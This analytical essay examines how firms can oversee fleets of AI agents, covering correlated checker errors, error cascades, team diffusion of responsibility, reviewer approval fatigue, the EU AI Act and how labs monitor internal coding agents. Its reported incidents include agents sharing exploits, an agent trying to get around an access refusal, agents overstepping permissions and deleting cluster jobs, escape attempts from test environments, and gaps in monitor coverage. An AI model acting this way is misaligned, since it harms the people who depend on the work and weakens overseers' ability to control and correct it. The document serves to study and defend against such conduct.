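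The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The study of Colombian law has less of this problem, and in it a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model, at 84.3% against 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer.

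Comparing models in pairs may understate the risk that they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that some problems cause every model to fail.

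A common remedy is to buy the checker from a different supplier, as ViableOS does for its auditing agent. This seems to help a little. In one of Chen's tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. In a harder test, the averages were 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.36 against 0.26, when they read 15 models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their written answers. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the models, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a checker.

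That conclusion may not hold for the retailer, because the models in those tests had error rates far above 1%. If two checkers each err 1% of the time, the formula implies that reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint errors by roughly a quarter, from about 0.37% to 0.27%. A second supplier would then be worth having, but joint errors would still be 27 times as common as with independent checkers. The correlations might also be quite different for refunds and bank details than for quiz questions.

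The retailer can make the checker more independent by giving it different evidence. A checker that reads the thief's email starts from the same false information as the agent it checks. If the checker instead calls the supplier on a phone number already on file, it can catch the fraud even if it runs on the same model as the agent. However, some suppliers will take days to answer, so those that really have changed banks will be paid late.

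Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this on the same claim, they share an error. The retailer could ask whether a refund complies with its policy and, separately, whether the refund breaks it. In the tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were false without an answer key. It can't detect a shared mistake when each model's two answers are consistent with each other.

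### How errors spread

An error can also cause others, as the wrong note about a supplier's returns did. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. The first failure leads to k others, those lead to k² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the error spreads until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. These are averages, so most errors may go nowhere while a few spread widely.

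A firm can lower k by isolating groups of agents from one another. Suppose 18 agents read each note and each has a 5% chance of repeating an error in it. Then k is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, and one bad note leads to ten failures on average, counting the first. If the retailer splits the agents into two groups with separate notes, only nine agents read each one. This halves k to 0.45 and cuts the average number of failures by more than four-fifths, to about 1.8.

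But isolation stops useful notes too. If one group learns that a supplier has moved its warehouse, the other will keep sending returns to the old address until it finds out for itself. The retailer could let notes pass between groups only after a check, which would delay the useful ones without blocking them.

Agents can pass exploits to one another through a shared channel. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents in which agents became more capable attackers by using exploits that others had posted on a message board. The foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

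Isolation doesn't help when all the groups fail for the same reason. If a model update makes every refund agent too generous, they will all start overpaying, even if they never communicate. The retailer can reduce this risk by updating one group first and comparing its results with the others' for a week, but it then has to run two versions at once and wait longer for improvements.

Even accurate information can cause trouble if every agent reacts to it in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to keep avoiding the quieter of two routes, which left the whole group worse off. People's habits varied more, and they spread out more evenly between the routes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that left capacity unused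 after they all saw the same record of past success. Groups wasted less when each agent also received a different number than when all nine received the same one. If the retailer sent all its payment agents one alarming message about fraud, they might all stop paying suppliers at the same time.

### Teams in which nobody owns the result

Dividing a task can also make agents less careful about the outcome. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager and eight coders all ran on the same Claude model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide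 how many missed cases to accept. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a firm can't infer how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from the team's performance on a different task.

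Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when others are around. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

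This is good evidence but not proof, since the researchers observed the behaviors instead of varying them, and relied on an AI model to identify them in the transcripts. The explanation also fitted the news task less well. The coders were not necessarily disobedient, since each had instructions to write one part of the program. An agent that freely rewrote its colleagues' work would pose other dangers.

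Reviewing each piece of work before accepting it did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone. This brought the teams back to roughly the single agents' level on the sepsis task, but the Opus 4.6 team was still 8 points behind on the news task.

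Separation of duties doesn't solve this problem, because a second agent can approve every part without any agent checking the whole. A safety lead can check the whole, but the role conflicts with narrow permissions, since an agent that can change any file can do damage anywhere. The retailer could let one agent test the whole process, from return to price change, and halt it, but require a person to approve any repair. It's uncertain how well this would work, because the safety leads in the experiment could make repairs themselves.

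The agents in those teams at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that share a resource but serve different people, much as the retailer's units share money and stock but have different targets. In 77 scenarios, they compared one coordinator that handled everyone's requests with a team in which each person had a separate agent. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with the team's agents able to message one another:

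| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead that ranked jobs by value |
| Programmers' queue for merging code | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | Strict booking instructions, which raised success to 95.3% |
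| Group's food order or trip | One person's specific request honored | About twice the team's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The teams failed for different reasons. In the largest teams sharing a computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in at least a third of cases the request was not yet in its working context when it checked out.

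A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another. A lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead check out hardly changed the group orders. When failed orders were rerun with Opus 5, the agents honored the request 46% of the time with no change, 47% with a lead, and 73% with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better when they couldn't message one another (81%) than when they could (70%).

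Paliskara and colleagues summarize earlier comparisons of agent teams and single agents, which had mixed results. In one, a single agent often matched a team of identical agents. In another, covering 260 configurations, coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. In a third, simulated firms staffed by agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned with the intended values.

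Putting one coordinator in charge of everything would be a mistake for the retailer. The largest teams in *Worse Together* had 52 agents, and no single agent could track 100,000 daily actions. A mistake by that agent could also affect every unit. But a coordinator could handle a narrow conflict, such as the loop between price cuts and returns, which falls under Beer's coordination function.

### An AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

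A firm might also have one agent supervise another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office vending trial, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. It set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval.

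The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour, the new manager, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Tracking only discounts would have made Seymour look successful.

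The two agents also missed some of the same problems. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. On some nights they messaged each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

Procedures worked better than the manager. Anthropic had Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic offers. A third agent, which designed custom merchandise, also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division between its job and Claudius's. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so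 it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

Andon Labs has since opened whole shops and cafés run by agents. In each, a lead agent serves as a "mechanical CEO" over others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, according to *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (Shopifreaks, 2026). The results so far are poor. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Stockholm café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup. Its agent, Mona, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to *Mona, the AI running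 a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

The agents at the café and at a shop in San Francisco both had trouble with memory. An Andon Labs staff member explained that Mona forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the shop's agent, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself.

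These trials had no comparison group, and a café can fail for many reasons besides its manager. But a firm can enforce its limits without relying on an agent's memory. A purchasing system with a monthly cap on each item would have rejected most of the gloves, whether or not Mona remembered the earlier orders.

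## What human reviewers can absorb

Some decisions need a person however well a firm limits its agents, and the retailer has 20 people to make them. They can approve actions in advance, supervise agents as they work, or review finished cases. These arrangements differ in what a reviewer sees, how long a real judgment takes, and what the reviewer can still change.

### Before, during and after

Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent the harm altogether. When an agent requests a change to a supplier's bank details, the reviewer sees the proposal, the agent's reasons and perhaps the email that prompted it. To judge the request properly, the reviewer also has to call the supplier, which may take ten minutes or have to wait until the supplier's office opens.

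Under supervision, the reviewer watches an agent's steps as they happen and can halt it partway through. If the retailer's agents work around the clock, they take about 4,200 actions an hour. Twenty people dividing these actions among themselves during one eight-hour shift would each see a new one every 17 seconds, and nobody would be watching for the other 16 hours. Being able to stop an agent adds little to a reviewer's effective variety if each action is over before the reviewer has understood it. Supervision works better for long jobs. If an agent takes an hour to reprice the whole catalog and starts badly, a reviewer can still stop it before it changes most of the prices.

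A reviewer who opens a finished case can see how it turned out and compare it with similar ones. The retailer's estimate of just under ten minutes per action assumes this kind of review. The reviewer can still correct a record at that point, but may not be able to recover money sent to a thief. Reviewing finished cases is more useful for changing how agents handle future ones, since one finding can lead to new instructions for every agent.

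In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reacting to agents' actions can never be enough. Approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. She saves little time if she approves each reply, but if she reads only a periodic summary, she may learn too late that the agent has discussed unpublished work with a journalist.

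Baum and colleagues propose that a human supervisor set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the agent's records and revise what she set. They build on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep doing well, because attention wanders and odd events come to seem normal, so Baum and colleagues put more of the effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

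Their argument is most convincing for low-stakes, reversible actions, and the conditions for escalation allow for approval of the few actions a firm can't undo. But rules set in advance cover only what somebody foresaw, so they can miss drift A, which is a new kind of bad action.

### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose drift A alarms the retailer's managers, and they require approval for all 10,000 daily actions in the supplier-payments unit. Each of the 20 reviewers then has 500 to review. If breaks and meetings take one hour of the eight-hour day, each action gets about 50 seconds. To give each action the usual time of just under ten minutes, the retailer would need 200 reviewers.

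In fifty seconds, a reviewer can catch some errors, such as a $45,000 payment on a $450 invoice, but can't find out whether a supplier has really changed banks. An agent can write a plausible explanation for the change in a few seconds, whether or not it is true. To check it, the reviewer has to find the contract and past invoices and call the supplier. When work takes much longer to check than to do, faster agents add to the reviewers' load without making any single check quicker.

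Good writing makes the problem worse, because an agent's notes can be as tidy when the agent is wrong as when it is right. A clerk who hadn't understood a case often left gaps or contradictions in the notes, so a supervisor knew where to look.

### Review when output doubles

Software companies have already met this problem. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests (proposed changes to code) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

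Across the company, the number of proposed changes grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who tried to read everything would have had roughly three and a half times as much code to review.

The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Given the growth in volume, this drop implies that the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

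The median reviewer, however, still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seemed to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful work. The company got more careful review by adding reviewers, and automated checks and approvals without comment covered the rest of the growth. Some of those approvals were surely sound, since a good change may need no comment.

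The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, because engineers usually reverse a change quickly if it brings down a service, and many more such failures would probably have raised the share. But a reversal happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix. The share therefore does not capture security holes that nobody has found, or code that will be hard to maintain next year.

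He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8, so developers had more faults to undo even though each change was no more likely to need undoing. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out more gradual damage.

The retailer would face the same difficulty if it judged its agents by how many refunds it later reversed. Customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few return money they shouldn't have received. In drift A, suppliers would complain only once they noticed their payments were missing. In drift B, hardly anyone would go back to correct the reason for a return.

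The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who most resemble the retailer, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%.

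Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had written the code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

Developers also use AI to help review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand changes or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether AI-written comments on those changes were valid, so using AI added some checking. The study's correlations did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a large volume of changes.

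### How carefully people approve

For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

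The testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through. If they had done as well on those as on the whole set, they would have refused about 16. So the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, much as pairs of models share errors.

Anthropic published these results while making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in showing a stark contrast. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a reviewer who would have to explain a lost payment might check more carefully. The exact rate may not apply to payments, but the decline during a session should still worry the retailer. At 50 seconds each, its reviewers would reach the fiftieth of their 500 approvals in about 42 minutes.

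The retailer's reviewers would stop about 14 of the 100 bad changes of bank details each day if they did as well as the testers, and five if they did only as well as the tired testers. An agent that resubmitted a refused change would have a good chance of getting it past the next reviewer.

Five refusals a day are better evidence of drift A, though, than the one bad change that a random sample of the whole firm's actions contains on average. The retailer would benefit only if somebody collected the refusals and looked for a common cause. Each of the 20 reviewers would make only one refusal every four days, which nobody would find alarming. The same staff could instead examine 1,000 of the unit's 10,000 actions properly and find about ten bad changes, without delaying the other 9,000.

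Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. But by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and almost all of those users had rules broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

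The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. They may reject a safe plan because they want the job done another way, but the difference suggests they engage more with a whole plan than with a single command. The retailer could ask a reviewer to approve the plan for a week's price changes instead of thousands of separate prices. The payment and pricing systems would then have to stop agents from departing from an approved plan.

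### Starbucks Korea's Tank Day

Approvals can fail even when there is only one thing to approve. On May 18, 2026, Starbucks Korea launched "Tank Day", a promotion for a large tumbler called the Tank, with the slogan "Tak on the desk!" May 18 is the day South Koreans commemorate the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, in which troops killed many civilians. "Tak" is the sound of a thump (The Korea Times, *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*, 2026). After a student activist died under police torture in 1987, the authorities claimed he had collapsed when an investigator struck a desk with a "tak". Weekly payments at the chain fell by 26.3% (Inside Retail, 2026).

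News reports only partly support the common story that seven people in a four-stage process approved an offensive slogan written by AI. The parent company, Shinsegae Group, found that some of the seven had signed off without opening the attached design, and that staff had skipped the legal review used for earlier campaigns (Malay Mail, 2026). But the company had settled the name and date on April 15, according to Inside Retail, and the marketing team added the slogan on May 8 without telling management. On this account, the approvers passed the name "Tank Day" and the date, which were already a bad combination, but never saw the slogan.

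AI's part in the affair is also uncertain. The employees told investigators that they had asked an AI system for suggestions. Thomson Reuters says they did, but Malay Mail says this was unclear. The employees had an obvious reason to blame AI, and three of the five refused to hand over their phones. Police searched the company's headquarters on August 5, partly to establish how staff had planned and approved the promotion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Conduct First Search and Seizure at Starbucks Korea Headquarters*.

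The four stages of approval were also less thorough than they sound. Bizhankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment* lists them as the person in charge, the team leader, the head of the division and the chief executive, so the first approval came from the person proposing the campaign. A separate Bizhankook report cites unnamed insiders who said that the company's AI tool for checking wording made final reviewers less alert, because they felt the text had already been checked. This is weak evidence, but it fits the way responsibility was lost in the teams of AI agents that built the sepsis program.

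To prevent problems like the late slogan, the retailer could build its software so that an approval applies only to the exact version the reviewer saw. If an agent changes the account number or the amount afterwards, the payment system should cancel the approval and ask again.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

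A reviewer could understand automation bias and still have only 50 seconds per case. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it sets no maximum workload and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A firm could therefore give its reviewers every power listed in Article 14 and still leave them unable to use those powers well.

Most of the retailer's agents probably fall outside the article. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that handles refunds has transparency duties and becomes high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions, while an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk.

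The Act originally required duties on uses such as recruitment to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The delay was still a proposal when Nannini and colleagues published their analysis in April 2026, so a firm should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

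Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent system cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, a firm can't make such a system compliant just by having more people sign off on its work.

Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules in advance, with conditions for escalation and later inspection, may count as oversight under Article 14. That reading would help firms with few reviewers, but someone must still be able to interrupt the system while it runs.

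### Who takes the blame

One objection to human oversight is that it can protect everyone except the reviewer from blame. If a reviewer approves 500 actions in a day and one of them sends $80,000 to a thief, the log will list the reviewer's name beside that payment, but it may not record that the reviewer had 50 seconds to decide and no way to call the supplier. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

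One defense of oversight is that people take more care when their names are on a decision, which is plausible if they have the time and evidence to refuse. The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

Baum and colleagues have a better reply. They would make the person who sets the terms of an agent's work answer for the result, which they call strict moral answerability. That person is answerable even when not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues also separate failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, for which different people may be responsible. At the retailer, the managers might never have required a phone call before a change of bank details, or someone might have left the requirement out of the agents' instructions.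 The agents might have ignored it, or nobody might have read the records afterwards. The reviewer could be responsible for only some of these failures.

This puts more responsibility on the managers who chose to require 500 approvals a day, but it doesn't protect the reviewer's job. At Starbucks Korea, Shinsegae's chairman said he took full responsibility, but the group dismissed the chief executive and removed five marketing team members from their duties. The mayor of Gwangju accused the chairman of shielding himself behind his employees.

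The retailer could give its reviewers some protection by recording how long they had for each case and which documents they opened. It could also let them mark a case "not reviewed" and return it without penalty. Unreviewed payments would then accumulate where managers could see them, and the managers would have to hire more reviewers, require fewer approvals, or release the payments under their own names.

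## Using AI models to monitor agents

An AI model can read all 100,000 actions the retailer's agents take each day and pass the suspicious ones to the 20 reviewers, who would then spend their ten minutes per case on actions that are more likely to be a problem. The model can only judge what the firm has recorded, so the firm needs to set up its records first.

### What to record

For each action, the record should show which agent acted, which model version and instructions it used, which tools it called and what they returned. If the model writes out its reasoning before acting, the record should include that too, although some suppliers provide only a summary. The results should come directly from the payment system or database, because the agent's account may be wrong. In drift A, the thief's email and the missing phone call show up only in the agents' inputs and tool calls, not in their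 reports of success.

AI-safety researchers have proposed similar records for agents generally, which they call visibility measures. Agents would carry identifiers that let anyone dealing with them find out who runs them, and operators would keep activity logs for investigators. Inside a firm, identifiers mainly help reviewers find the causes of problems. If three of 40 payment agents received new instructions on Monday and those three made all the bad changes, a reviewer can see the pattern only if every log entry includes the agent's identity and version. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, describes giving an agent an account for a single job, with only the permissions that job needs and no employee's identity attached.

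The firm also has to keep the records long enough to search them again. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched old transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during security tests. The search left out one set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found all four incidents. Keeping records for a long time also creates a privacy risk, since the retailer's records would be full of customers' addresses and complaints.

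### Complete records that don't settle the question

A complete and authentic log of an agent's actions may not show whether a person could have stopped them. For example, a log might show that an agent changed a supplier's account number at 10:14, that its permissions allowed the change, and that nobody has altered the log entry since. To determine whether a person could have stopped the change, an auditor would also need to know who was on duty with the authority to intervene and how long they had.

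Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, generalizes this point. A record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it shows what legal category the events belong to and how they relate to one another. Janssen works through four such questions:

| Question | What a plain log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the firm? | An agent sent something | Whether the content was protected and the recipient was outside |
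| Could a person have intervened? | The action took place | Who had authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did information cross an internal barrier? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
| Was the agent's authority valid? | The agent used a permission | Who granted it, its limits, and whether it was still in force |

In the third case, one agent can read confidential papers about a deal and another can write to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed. Any breach would lie in the connection between them, so a check that looks at one action at a time can't find it.

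The argument is close to true by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a record that lacks it. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer such questions from plain logs and from richer records, but the July report contains no results. Janssen also grants that a record with all the right links may still be false. The practical advice is still good, because many firms collect logs first and think of the questions later. Janssen ties this advice to Ashby's law, arguing that a legal requirement can serve as an essential variable only if the firm can measure it and act on the result. If the retailer recorded the source of the confirmation for each bank change, it could count unconfirmed changes every day without any AI.

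The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Janssen notes that the logging article does not explicitly require these links. The proposed delay to the high-risk duties is now final. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Council of the EU approved it in June 2026 and that the duties will start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

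OpenAI's own programming agents are hard to monitor because they can access some company systems and read the code of the safeguards around them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI disclosed in March, after running it for five months.

At OpenAI, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews an agent's session within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor reads the whole exchange, including the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, then assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity. The safety oversight and security incident teams investigate the cases it escalates. Staff see only the sessions that look problematic, which OpenAI says protects employees'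 privacy.

OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of sessions over five months. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local setups. About 1,000 sessions produced alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

Fewer than one session in 10,000 therefore produced a moderate alert. The agents could have rarely misbehaved, or the monitor could have missed a great deal. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. As reassurance, it reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own and scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. OpenAI concedes that the test is easier than real work in several respects. GovAI's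 *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that the comparison with employee reports is also weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

OpenAI's response to one of the monitor's findings is the best evidence that the monitor was useful. The monitor found that an agent, after being refused access to something, had tried to get around the restriction before giving up and complying. OpenAI traced this to the wording of its own instructions and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less common but did not stop. The retailer would want a monitor whose findings lead to similar fixes.

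Thirty minutes is quick by the standards of corporate security. Anthropic's guide cites a Ponemon Institute report that found organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. In that time, drift A would produce 6,700 bad changes. But a payment can go out in less than 30 minutes, so the retailer would have to hold payments to newly changed accounts until the monitor had read the case.

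### What Anthropic and Google have disclosed

Anthropic has published more about how a monitor's flags reach human reviewers. Its April 2026 risk update describes two monitors for its internal agents, one that reads only what an agent writes and one that also reads what the agent was given. Each flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. Another automated stage discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarized the rest, and researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week.

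The second stage also discarded important flags. In two incidents, the model Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither flag reached a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to focus on more serious risks. A firm that measured only the first stage would have counted both as successful detections.

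Coverage varies widely with the kind of work. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitor that reads both sides of the exchange covered 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. The monitor that reads only the agent's output covered all the reasoned output from common agent programs. Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the system but withholds the details from the public version of the report.

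Anthropic discovered one gap in its monitoring only after an agent caused damage. An employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. That agent started other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that monitoring covered most other internal use of its frontier agents by the end of August. The company had also added a classifier to its security tests. If an agent tries to break out of the test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

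When Google DeepMind announced its plans for overseeing agents in June 2026, it compared them to potential insider threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). It ran a prototype monitor on one million coding tasks. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that most of the flagged events came from misinterpretation, not malice, and that the system was already monitoring the company's Gemini Spark agent live for problems such as accidental data deletion. For coding agents, a person reviews suspicious actions afterwards, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) confirms that monitoring is now part of its internal use of agents.

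OpenAI and Google both report that most of the cases their monitors flagged involved agents that misread a task or pursued it too eagerly, which is encouraging for a retailer whose main worry is drift. But monitors catch open mistakes more easily than careful deception, so the flagged cases are not a representative sample of what agents do.

GovAI, a research organization, concludes that outsiders can't judge from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published how effective the companies' monitoring is. It wants companies to report how much of each kind of traffic they monitor, what share of realistic planted attacks reaches a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. The retailer needs the same figures for its own monitoring.

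### How many flags reach the reviewers

Suppose the retailer's monitor reads every action during drift A. Its recall is 80%, so it catches 80 of the 100 bad changes. Its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions it wrongly flags, is 1%, which sounds low but applies to 99,900 actions and produces 999 false alarms. The reviewers receive 1,079 flags and have time for 1,000. In general, if b is the share of actions that are bad, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

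rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

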